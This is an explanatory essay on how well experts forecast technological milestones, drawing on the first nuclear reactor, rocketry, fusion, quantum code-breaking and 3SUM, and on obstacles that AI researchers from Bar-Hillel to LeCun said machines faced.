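
The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet has a column for "expert authority", which records how a prediction was reached, but none for whether a person is an expert. The 62 entries labelled "expert authority" seem to include both experts who gave no reasons and outsiders who relied on experts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

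Armstrong then compared the forecasters by occupation. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives median dates for the same groups, with duplicates and other doubtful entries removed.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
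| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The people closest to the subject expected AI much sooner than outsiders did, although the last two medians come from only six people each. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that either some groups know more or their predictions are biased. People who think AGI is near are more likely to choose a career in it, so AGI researchers would look optimistic even if they learned nothing about timing from their work. People with striking views are also more likely to publish them. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

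These figures cannot show which group is right, because most of the predicted dates have not yet come. The most informative result that still holds after the correction may be that forecasters before and after 2000 predicted human-level AI in a similar number of years. This is reasonable when nobody knows how many steps remain, provided that forecasters also give a wide range, though critics often take it as a sign of bias. A forecast recorded as a single year doesn't show whether the forecaster gave such a range.

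Armstrong and Sotala distinguish *grind*, which is progress through hard work and money, from *insight*, which is progress through unexpected ideas. People can estimate grind tolerably well. Even for video games, which involve a lot of creative work, announced release dates are often too optimistic but rarely absurd. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove it, and Armstrong and Sotala took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not imminent. Mathematicians at least knew what they had to prove, whereas a forecaster of AGI would have to predict insights without knowing what they are, or show that grind is enough.

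### Sorting AI questions by feedback

AI experts answer very different kinds of questions, and a single verdict on their reliability would be wrong for some of those questions. The following table sorts four example questions by how soon the expert learns the answer.

| Question | When the expert learns the answer | Past cases to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change to the training improve the system? | After the experiment | Many |
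| What will the best system score on this benchmark next year? | Within a year | Dozens, across many benchmarks |
| Will systems still be unable to learn continually in five years? | In five years, if people agree on a test | Few, often disputed |
| When will HLMI exist? | When it arrives | None |

Researchers who have run many experiments should have good intuitions about the first question. They can practise answering the second and track their accuracy, and a formula may do even better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat human judges in 63 and lost in 8. Formulas need a reliable measure, a set of similar cases and conditions that don't change much. Benchmark scores provide the measure and the similar cases, but a change in training methods can make conditions too unstable.

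Officials most need help with the third question. Specialists get good feedback on whether a limitation exists today, but very little on how long limitations last. They could get more by writing down a test for each obstacle they name, and the probability that some system will pass it within one, two and five years. After a few years, others could score these answers with Cooke's method. Specialists can't practise this way on the fourth question, so a specialist's date for HLMI should have a range at least as wide as a thoughtful outsider's unless the specialist can explain why it should be narrower.

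### Technical knowledge in AI and in politics

Tetlock's experts did no better than newspaper readers, but AI researchers may still do better than the public. People who work on AI forecasting give several reasons why technical knowledge should count for more in AI than in geopolitics. Most adults have followed politics for years and roughly understand how governments behave, while few have any idea how engineers train a neural network. Political forecasters can often start from a long record of similar events, such as how often incumbents lose elections or border disputes turn into wars, but there is no comparable record for machines that do every job. An outsider who knows AI mainly from headlines may see seventy years of hype and expect more, without being able to tell whether the latest systems are different.

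Those who trust general forecasters reply that these forecasters can read the experts' papers and surveys too, and are better at weighing conflicting opinions. They also point out that much of what people want to know about AI is not technical. An engineer has no special knowledge of whether a government will restrict chips or whether two powers will go to war, and those events affect when AI arrives and what it does. Grace and colleagues warn about AI researchers' forecasting skill, but still think that familiarity with the technology and its past puts these researchers in a good position to make educated guesses.

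The argument for technical knowledge is strongest when a question concerns what laboratories could build and the answer depends on facts that outsiders don't know or can't interpret. A researcher may know that systems fail a test because of how it presents the questions, and that someone could fix this in a month. A general forecaster who sees only consistently low scores would miss this. To predict when machines will have taken over most jobs, the same researcher has to guess about costs, laws and public opinion, and has no more practice at that than anyone else. Forecasting tournaments on AI have given specialists and superforecasters the same questions, which makes it possible to measure how much technical knowledge helps when the answers arrive soon.

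## What a settled theory lets experts say about obstacles

AI researchers may struggle to name what a future system needs because they lack a settled theory like the bridge engineer's. If so, specialists in well-understood fields should do much better. Nuclear physics is a good test case, because the physicists behind the first reactor went from guesses to precise measurements in under four years and left records of both.

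### Two dismissals of atomic power

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal *Nature*, he warned people who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". *The Times*, in a report reproduced by Today in Science History, had him saying that anyone who expected a source of power from these atoms was "talking moonshine". Both are reporters' wordings, so his exact words are uncertain, but the meaning is the same in both.

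In 1933, physicists split nuclei by firing charged particles at them. Most of the particles missed, so an experiment used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. A source of power would need a reaction that sustained itself, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of one that same month. In his chain reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more than one neutron, and these split further nuclei.

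Szilard identified the obstacle correctly but gave up just as other people were overcoming it. He knew he needed an element that gives off more neutrons than it takes in, and he spent years failing to find one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron, and Szilard heard the news in early January.

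Szilard now wanted to keep the subject secret from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, saw no urgency. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" He then explained that there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons and so allowed a chain reaction. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10 per cent. Szilard taped this account from memory long afterwards.

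Yudkowsky cites Fermi's doubts about a chain reaction as an example of an expert misjudging how far off a milestone was, but Fermi had a specific reason for them. According to a history from the American Institute of Physics, he thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons, and nobody had yet counted them. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn set up a neutron source beside some uranium and saw the new neutrons within an afternoon.

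### Counting neutrons

By the summer of 1940, physicists could state the problem in full. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter II. Statement Of The Problem*, part of the US government's official history by the physicist Henry Smyth, lists four things that can happen to a neutron in a mass of uranium. It can escape through the surface, be captured by uranium without causing a split, be captured by an impurity, or split a nucleus and release new neutrons. The chain reaction continues if the neutrons gained from splitting at least make up for those lost in the other three ways.

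Physicists summarised this competition in one number, the *multiplication factor* k, which Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* defines as the ratio of new neutrons to the neutrons originally present. If 100 neutrons produce 105, k is 1.05, and after 100 generations there are about 13,000. If they produce 99, k is 0.99, and after 100 generations 37 are left. A chain reaction therefore needs k to reach 1.

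Each loss had its own remedy. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because escape depends on surface area and splitting depends on volume. Purer materials reduce capture by impurities. To reduce capture by the uranium itself, physicists could slow the neutrons in a *moderator*, a light material such as graphite, and arrange the uranium in lumps. Because a larger pile does not reduce capture, physicists calculated k for an imaginary pile of infinite size, from which no neutron escapes. If that value is below 1, no real pile of the same materials will work.

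The theory also showed when a remedy for one loss made another worse. In 1939 Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water, saw more neutrons emitted than the uranium absorbed, and concluded that the mixture would probably sustain a reaction. A visitor, George Placzek, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons. Using less water would reduce that loss but increase capture by the uranium. Szilard abandoned water at once, and his simple calculations in July favoured graphite.

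Knowing what to calculate did not yet tell anyone the answer. In a 1954 talk that AIP published, Fermi explained that k was the product of three quantities: the number of neutrons that uranium emits for each slow neutron it absorbs, the share of slow neutrons that the uranium absorbs rather than the graphite, and the share of neutrons that avoid capture while slowing down. The best possible design gives a product of about 1.1. Each measurement could be wrong by about 20%, which makes the error in the product

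√(20² + 20² + 20²) ≈ 35%.

Fermi said they learned hardly anything from a result of 0.9 or 1.1 with an error of 0.3 either way. He thought temperament strongly influenced the published values, with optimists pushing them up and pessimists like himself keeping them low.

These physicists had a nearly complete list of obstacles and a formula that connected them. Their judgements still depended on personality, because the answer was close to the threshold and their instruments were crude.

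### From 0.87 to a working reactor

Fermi's group measured the whole product at once. In the summer of 1941 they built a graphite cube about 8 feet on each side, containing about 7 tons of uranium oxide in iron cans. They put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the top. From this they could calculate k for an infinite pile of the same design. A second, somewhat larger pile gave a k of 0.87 that autumn.

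That was 0.13 too low, but Fermi called it "a firm point to start from", and his team knew what to improve. The iron cans absorbed neutrons and could be removed, and both the oxide and the graphite could be purer. Smyth records that everyone agreed such changes would raise k, though nobody could be certain that it would pass 1.

| Date | Materials | k for an infinite pile |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial uranium oxide, 2 to 5% impurities | 0.87 |
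| May 1942 | Oxide with under 1% impurities | about 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Oxide purified with ether | 1.007 |
| Late 1942 | Purified oxide in the best graphite | about 1.04 |
| Late 1942 | Uranium metal in graphite | about 1.07 |

Forecasts improved along with the measurements. On 1 July 1942, before any pile had passed a reproduction factor of 1, the project's leader Arthur Compton predicted that pure uranium oxide and graphite would give between 1.04 and 1.05 with the air removed from the pile. The best oxide lattice later gave about 1.04 with the air still in it.

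The last forecast was of how large the pile had to be. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the builders stacked the full-scale pile in Chicago layer by layer and tracked the square of its effective radius divided by the neutron intensity at its centre. This figure would fall to zero when the pile became large enough to sustain a reaction. It was 25 after layer 51 and 9.5 after layer 54, and a straight line through these points reaches zero just before layer 56. The builders stopped at layer 57, and on 2 December 1942 they withdrew the neutron-absorbing strips that had held the reaction back. Leakage had used up almost all of the surplus, leaving an effective k of about 1.0006.

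Even then the theory was not perfect. Smyth notes that the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments had underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004.

The physicists were much less accurate about the date. In 1940 they estimated that finding out whether the reaction would work would take about a year and $100,000. They took about two years to measure a k above 1 and nearly five more months to get the pile running. Smyth blames the supply of materials. At the end of 1941, the world's stock of uranium metal consisted of a few grams of good metal and a few pounds of very impure powder. Most physicists familiar with the problem already thought that a pile would probably work. Building one would have been the quickest test, but they had to wait nearly nine months for enough material.

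The reactor partly supports Yudkowsky's view, because physicists completed their list only about two and a half years before they reached the goal. But a forecaster who inferred that a complete list means success is near would have been badly wrong about fusion.

### A Moon rocket that weighed too much

A specialist can also apply settled physics correctly and reach a wrong conclusion. In 1941 the Canadian scientist J. W. Campbell published a calculation of what it would take to fly a rocket to the Moon. He concluded that the rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound there and back, a result Arthur C. Clarke later made famous. Clarke found nothing wrong with the mathematics. He blamed the result on Campbell choosing a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity near the ground.

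A rocket gains speed by throwing material backwards. If it must gain a speed v and its exhaust leaves at speed u, then

mass at take-off / mass after burning = e^(v/u).

Leaving the Earth takes roughly 12 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 2 km/s, about that of the German V-2 rocket of the 1940s, the mass ratio is e⁶, or about 403. With 4.5 km/s, about the best that liquid hydrogen and oxygen can reach, it is about 14. Because the speeds are in an exponent, modest changes in the assumptions have large effects. A slow climb that wastes another 3 km/s raises the ratio for the 2 km/s exhaust from 403 to about 1,800.

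Tanks and engines also add weight. If they weigh a tenth as much as the fuel, then with the better exhaust speed, fuel makes up 93% of the take-off weight and the tanks and engines another 9.3%. Together these exceed the total take-off weight, so a single rocket cannot do the job. Two rockets can, if one sits on top of the other and the lower one is dropped once it is empty. Each has to supply only 6 km/s, and 19% of its starting weight is left over as load, so the final cargo is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6% of the take-off weight. Even the poor exhaust speed of 2 km/s becomes workable in principle with six stages, at about 1,250 tons of rocket for each ton of cargo.

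Anyone who calculated the mass ratio for one large rocket would have found a real obstacle, but would have been wrong to conclude that people could not reach the Moon. Other designers already knew this. Gizmodo's *The Union Jack on the Moon* describes a 1939 British design for a moonship with a column of nearly 2,500 small solid-fuel rockets, which the crew would have shed as they burned out.

Enthusiasts also misjudged the remedy. Time's *Interplanetary Travel*, from soon after the Second World War, cites a calculation that a 100-ton ship would need nearly 8,000 tons of gasoline and liquid oxygen to reach space. That is a mass ratio of about 81, which implies an exhaust speed of 2.7 km/s if the ship has to reach 12 km/s. The article concludes that prewar energy sources could barely manage this even in theory, and looks to atomic energy instead. The British designers also replaced their column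 of rockets with one atomic-powered stage. But the Apollo astronauts flew to the Moon in 1969 on chemical fuels. Their rocket weighed about 3,000 tons at take-off and the returning capsule 5 to 6 tons, so Campbell's ratio of weight to cargo was too high by a factor of millions.

### Fusion and the product it needs

The British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions for a fusion reactor in 1955, so researchers have known since then what they need to achieve. Such a reactor would join light nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, in a gas so hot that electrons separate from their nuclei. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain how Lawson's criterion relates energy gain to three measurable quantities: the fuel's density n, its temperature T, and its *energy confinement time* τ, which measures how long the fuel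 holds its heat.

The required product follows from a balance of gains and losses. The hot fuel contains energy of 3nT per unit of volume and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ. Fusion heats the fuel at a rate of n²RE/4, where R measures how readily the nuclei react and E is the part of the energy from each reaction that stays in the fuel. For the fuel to keep itself hot without outside heating, the gain must at least equal the loss:

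n × T × τ ≥ 12T² / (R × E).

In the useful temperature range, about 100 to 200 million degrees, R grows roughly as T², so the temperature cancels out of the right-hand side. This leaves a fixed requirement of about 3 × 10²¹, in units of particles per cubic metre times kiloelectronvolts times seconds. A reactor with fuel 250,000 times thinner than air, at 170 million degrees, would have to hold its heat for about two seconds.

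Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, researchers increased this product roughly ten-thousandfold, and the Japanese machine JT-60U reached about half the required value. The record for machines that confine the fuel with magnets then hardly moved for a quarter of a century, although someone extending the curve in 1998 would have expected self-heating fuel within a few years. The next step required a much larger machine, which took governments decades to agree on and build. In 2006 seven partners signed an agreement to build this machine, an international reactor called ITER, and planned to switch it on in 2016. Under a schedule revised in 2024, it is due to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039.

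Meanwhile, another approach passed an important threshold in December 2022, when the US National Ignition Facility fired lasers carrying 2.05 megajoules at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) adds a chart of this kind of energy gain over time. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot, so a power station of this type would have to do about a hundred times better to break even.

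Promised dates for fusion power have slipped so often that *The Lever* (Paz-Soldan, Holland and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the subject, opens with a chapter called "Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away". The dates slipped partly because of a lack of money. A US government plan from 1976 made the date conditional on the budget and set out five levels of funding. The highest aimed at a demonstration power plant by about 1990, while the lowest would never have produced one. Actual spending later fell below even the lowest level.

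Lawson's criterion also left out some of the obstacles to fusion power. It specifies how long the fuel must hold its heat, but nobody could calculate how turbulence would let the heat out, so researchers had to build machines to learn that. A power plant also needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to make its own tritium. Wurzel and Hsu call the criterion only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion design becomes commercially viable. Researchers could therefore measure their progress towards self-heating fuel accurately and still know little about when fusion would supply electricity.

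### How many qubits it takes to break RSA

The measured size of an obstacle can shrink without any improvement in the hardware, as it has in quantum computing. Much of the internet relies on RSA encryption, which is secure only as long as nobody can find the prime factors of very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find them quickly. Quantum computers use *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of bits. Errors are frequent in real qubits, so designers combine many of them into one reliable *logical qubit*.

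The theory lets engineers calculate how large a machine must be. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) assumed a flat grid of qubits in which each operation fails about once in a thousand tries. They concluded that 20 million of these noisy qubits could break a 2048-bit key, a common size. The number of qubits multiplied by the running time was a hundredth of comparable earlier estimates. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) reduced the number of qubits further under the same hardware assumptions.

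| | 2019 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy qubits | 20 million | under 1 million |
| Logical qubits | about 6,200 | about 1,400 |
| Costly logical operations | 2.6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Running time | 8 hours | under a week |

Part of this reduction comes from running the computation for longer. At its upper limits, the 2025 estimate comes to 168 million qubit-hours, compared with 160 million in 2019. But a slower version of the 2019 design would still have needed far more than a million qubits, so the reduction also required new methods. Someone who compared the machines of 2019 with the target of 20 million qubits would have been right about the gap for the best design of the time, but would have overestimated the gap for the 2025 design about twentyfold.

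The choice of target can matter as much as the design. In *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* (2026), Shaw calls experts' long focus on breaking RSA-2048 encryption "materially misguided". Work by Google and the quantum computing companies Oratomic and Alice & Bob indicates that a quantum computer will be able to break ECC-256, another widely used form of encryption, considerably earlier. A security official might have carefully tracked the obstacles to breaking RSA-2048 for years and still have planned for too late a date.

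Experts agree much more about the requirements than about the date. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 specialists how likely it was that somebody would build a quantum computer able to break standard encryption. The average answer was between 28% and 49% within ten years, and between 51% and 70% within fifteen, so the average estimate reaches 50% between about 2035 and 2040. These ranges are for the average and don't show how far individuals disagreed. *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* reports that half the respondents put the ten-year chance at roughly 50% or more.

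The ten-year figure is the highest in the survey's seven editions. Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, a company that specialises in protecting data against quantum computers, so they have a commercial interest in the threat. Mosca and Piani (2024) had already noted in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* that there is no known fundamental physical barrier to building a large quantum computer. Even so, some engineering obstacles may take longer than others to overcome, and the theory does not predict how fast companies will improve their qubits. New methods can also make a yearly survey out of date. The headline of *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), an article about the latest edition, is a question about whether the survey can keep up.

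### An exact target that looked out of reach

Computer scientists sometimes know their target even more exactly than physicists do. In the 3SUM problem, a computer must decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. In *all-pairs shortest paths* (APSP), the computer must find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the classical methods take about n³ steps. For decades, researchers found only tiny improvements. Many came to assume that nobody could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, however small, and these assumptions became known as the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses.

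They were useful because of *reductions*, which are proofs that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. Researchers used reductions to connect dozens of stubborn problems to these two. For instance, they knew that a faster way of comparing tree-shaped data would require a faster way of finding shortest paths. As *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) puts it, "one knew which obstacle needed to be overcome".

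In October 2026 they published methods that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. This refuted both hypotheses, which ruled out any fixed improvement to the exponent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had discovered the central algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The practical gain is negligible. On a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would save less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring overheads.

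The map of reductions proved reliable. The new algorithm solves a version of one problem about triangles in networks, and the known reductions extended the improvement to 3SUM, shortest paths, tree comparison and many other problems. It did not make satisfiability or orthogonal vectors, two famous problems that lack such a connection, any easier. Cremer and Whittlestone's map of AI abilities has the same purpose, but they based its arrows on judgement rather than proof.

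Experts judged the difficulty much less well. Many regarded the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, seemed useful only for computing a whole table, and this problem required a few scattered entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other mathematical identities and failed. The identity that worked dates from 1981 and the algorithm that Claude modified dates from 1982, so both had been available for more than forty years.

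A month later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different method for 3SUM on whole numbers. The method adapts known techniques, avoids matrix multiplication, and takes about five pages to explain. 3SUM had looked much harder than it was because many capable people had failed to solve it for so long.

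Earlier researchers had proved that 3SUM needs about n² steps if a program may use only certain simple comparisons. Those proofs remain correct, but the new algorithms also use other operations. As with the single-stage rocket, a sound result about one kind of solution did not apply to others.

### What the theories provided

In each of these fields, experts could say a good deal about what was missing. They had more trouble estimating how much was missing, because the answer often depended on the design. They could never predict from the theory alone when the obstacles would be overcome.

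| Goal | List of obstacles | Size of the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | Complete by 1940 | Measured from autumn 1941: k was 0.13 short | Estimated at one year, took over two |
| Moon rocket | Exhaust speed and weight | Exact for a given design, but hugely different between designs | None |
| Fusion power | Clear for self-heating fuel, partial for a power plant | Measured for self-heating fuel | Slipped repeatedly |
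| Breaking RSA-2048 | Number and quality of qubits | Calculated, but fell twentyfold in six years | Even odds between about 2035 and 2040 |
| Faster 3SUM | A lower exponent | Unknown until someone succeeded | None |

The reactor went best because its theory specified both what to measure and what value was needed. Fermi's group knew that k had to reach 1, measured it at 0.87, and could work out which materials were absorbing the missing neutrons. AI researchers have measurements such as METR's time horizon, but they have no such threshold and no theory for working out how much of the shortfall comes from poor memory and how much from poor planning.

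Several writers make a similar contrast about the dangers of AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare the risk that AI will wipe out humanity with the risk from an asteroid. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause extinction, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can model how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. They extend that relationship to large asteroids and estimate separately how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event.

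For AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. Some forecasters build a model anyway by assuming that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far more tenuous than anything in the asteroid calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's guess about that quantity spans eight orders of magnitude, which shows how loose the assumption is. Without a model or a record of similar events, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which a high estimate of extinction risk from an AI expert was at least a hundred times a low one from a superforecaster. Fermi had noticed temperament influencing physicists' judgements in the same way when their measurements were too crude to settle the matter.

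*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* adds that data can lead people to agree on asteroid impact rates even if their first estimates are far apart. Each new observation narrows the range of plausible rates until their initial beliefs no longer matter. But two people with different ideas of what AI is may look at the same new system and each see it as confirming their own view.

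The contrast with physics is weaker for forecasts of AI capabilities than for forecasts of extinction, because past test scores give forecasters a record of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat an event's uniqueness as a matter of degree. A physical theory would still leave some uncertainty, since the dates for the reactor and for fusion depended on uranium supplies and government budgets.

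Narayanan and Kapoor also object to governments imposing costly restrictions because of such numbers, but accept that the numbers may help private decision-makers. Fermi's 10 per cent was such a number. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard then borrowed 2,000 dollars from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium for the experiment with Zinn. Nobody has yet proposed a similarly cheap experiment that would settle how far away AGI is.

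## What became of the obstacles that AI experts named

AI researchers have no formula like the one for k, but since the 1950s experts have been saying what machines lack, and many of their statements are old enough to check. Each statement combines two claims, that machines lack something and that they cannot reach some milestone without it. An expert can be right about one and wrong about the other.

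Researchers may later overcome the obstacle through the kind of *insight* the expert called for, or through *scale*, which here means mainly more data and computing power. They may instead *bypass* it by reaching the milestone with machines that still lack what the expert described, or the obstacle may still *stand*.

### The box in the pen

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early full-time researcher on machine translation, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was a short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a child's play enclosure. Readers choose the enclosure because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same. He argued that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia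 as well as a dictionary, an idea he thought too fanciful to discuss.

Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that machines could not get it. Nobody wrote the encyclopedia he had in mind. Instead, developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, from which the networks learned much of what an encyclopedia contains and a good deal that it would leave out. Scale overcame the obstacle about sixty years after he named it, and current language models easily interpret "pen" as an enclosure in his example, "The box was in the pen."

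Engineers had bypassed Bar-Hillel's obstacle much earlier for everyday purposes. Google Translate had more than 500 million users by 2016, when it still mostly chose words according to how often they had occurred together in earlier translations. Tourists could tolerate it occasionally choosing the wrong sense of a word like "pen". Bar-Hillel had recommended less ambitious systems that worked with human editors, so his argument didn't imply that machine translation would be useless.

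### One layer and several

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ must then satisfy four conditions:

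0 ≤ t,  w₁ > t,  w₂ > t,  w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The two middle conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, so no amount of data or computing power will find one. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results, including that a perceptron can determine whether a picture has an odd number of black points only if at least one of its detectors takes input from every point.

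A second layer removes the contradiction. One unit turns on when at least one input is 1, another turns on when both are, and the output unit turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a good method for training networks with several layers. They wrote that their intuition was that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and that confirming or rejecting this was an important research problem.

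Minsky and Papert's proofs are still correct, but their intuition was wrong. Later researchers bypassed the proofs by using more layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that *backpropagation*, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, could train networks with several layers to form useful representations. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay critical of AI hype, says that their paper contains almost all the core technical innovations of deep learning, but that the data and computers of the 1980s were not enough to demonstrate how well the method works. The insight that Minsky and Papert had found lacking therefore arrived after 17 years, and it became important about 25 years after that, when there was enough data and computing power.

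Minsky and Papert labelled their view as an intuition, but many people remembered their book, *Perceptrons*, as a proof that neural networks were a dead end. The book's proofs covered only certain kinds of method, as did the older proofs about 3SUM.

### Chess and common sense

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for RAND. He argued that strong chess players see which part of the board matters and analyse only that, rather than counting out thousands of possible moves. For a program that had to count, the number of positions would multiply with every move it looked ahead, and Dreyfus saw no way to give a program the players' sense of what matters.

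Dreyfus lost to a chess program two years later, but he was an amateur, so the loss did little to refute his argument. Deep Blue was a much better test. In 1997 it beat the world champion by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had described human players well, but a machine did not have to play like them, so Deep Blue's builders bypassed the obstacle. In 2017 DeepMind researchers supplied something like the ability Dreyfus had said was missing. Their program, AlphaZero, learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and it beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

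Dreyfus's argument about common sense was broader. He thought that everyday understanding consists largely of skills, which people have because they have bodies and care about what happens to them, and that programmers could not write this understanding down as facts and rules. The best test of that claim was Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its staff spent decades entering millions of statements about the everyday world by hand, but Cyc never came close to a child's common sense.

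Dreyfus was therefore right about the method that most AI researchers of his time were using. But he and his brother Stuart also wrote in 1988 that a neural network would generalise as people do only if it had human-like needs and a human-like body. Language models have neither, yet they answer most everyday questions sensibly. It is harder to say whether they generalise as people do, and the claim about bodies is still unresolved for physical work.

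### Knowledge that text was supposed to lack

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed a test of common sense that seemed to need exactly what Bar-Hillel had described. In the sentence "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Levesque named such pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used an example of this kind in the 1970s. Because only one word changes, grammar does not show what "it" refers to, and Levesque and his co-authors tried to choose pairs that a machine could not resolve from simple statistics about which words occur together.

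For several years the schemas looked like an obstacle. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right, when guessing would get about half. In February 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 reached about 71%, and later that year a team at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90% with a language model further trained on thousands of similar questions. People score a little above 90%. The panellist who told Yudkowsky that the schemas would be out of reach for two years was therefore narrowly right.

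Some of the schemas were easier than Levesque had intended. Trichelair and co-authors found in 2018 that about 13.5% of the standard set could be answered from word associations, such as the one between racing cars and speed. A program that got all of these right and guessed the rest would score

0.135 + 0.865 × 0.5 ≈ 57%,

which is close to the best result of 2016. Flawed questions can explain that score, but they cannot explain 90%. Much larger models, trained on much more text, had acquired the knowledge the remaining questions required, or something that served as well.

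Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar claim in a January 2022 interview. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, and said that a model trained on text alone, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could correctly answer what would happen to the object. The interview had by then been published and discussed online, so a right answer to that exact question was weak evidence that the models had learned the principle. But they could also answer with different objects and surfaces, which they could not have copied from the interview.

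LeCun's best-known technical argument concerns length. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making an answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance of being right. LeCun concluded in 2023 that this problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

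The arithmetic is right, but it depends on errors being permanent. If the model notices and repairs 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and the same answer has a 90% chance of being correct. Developers later trained models with reinforcement learning, and the models learned to check their work and start again when something looked wrong. By 2026, models were completing tasks that take a skilled person many hours. This progress came from a new training method and more computing power, without the redesign LeCun had in mind.

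His larger claim is still open. In January 2025 he said that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. He expected systems that learn a model of the physical world, largely from video, to replace them. The three-year mark is January 2028, and as of December 2026 the leading systems are still built around language models. Developers now also train these models on images and with reinforcement learning, so people may disagree in 2030 about whether such models are of the "current kind".

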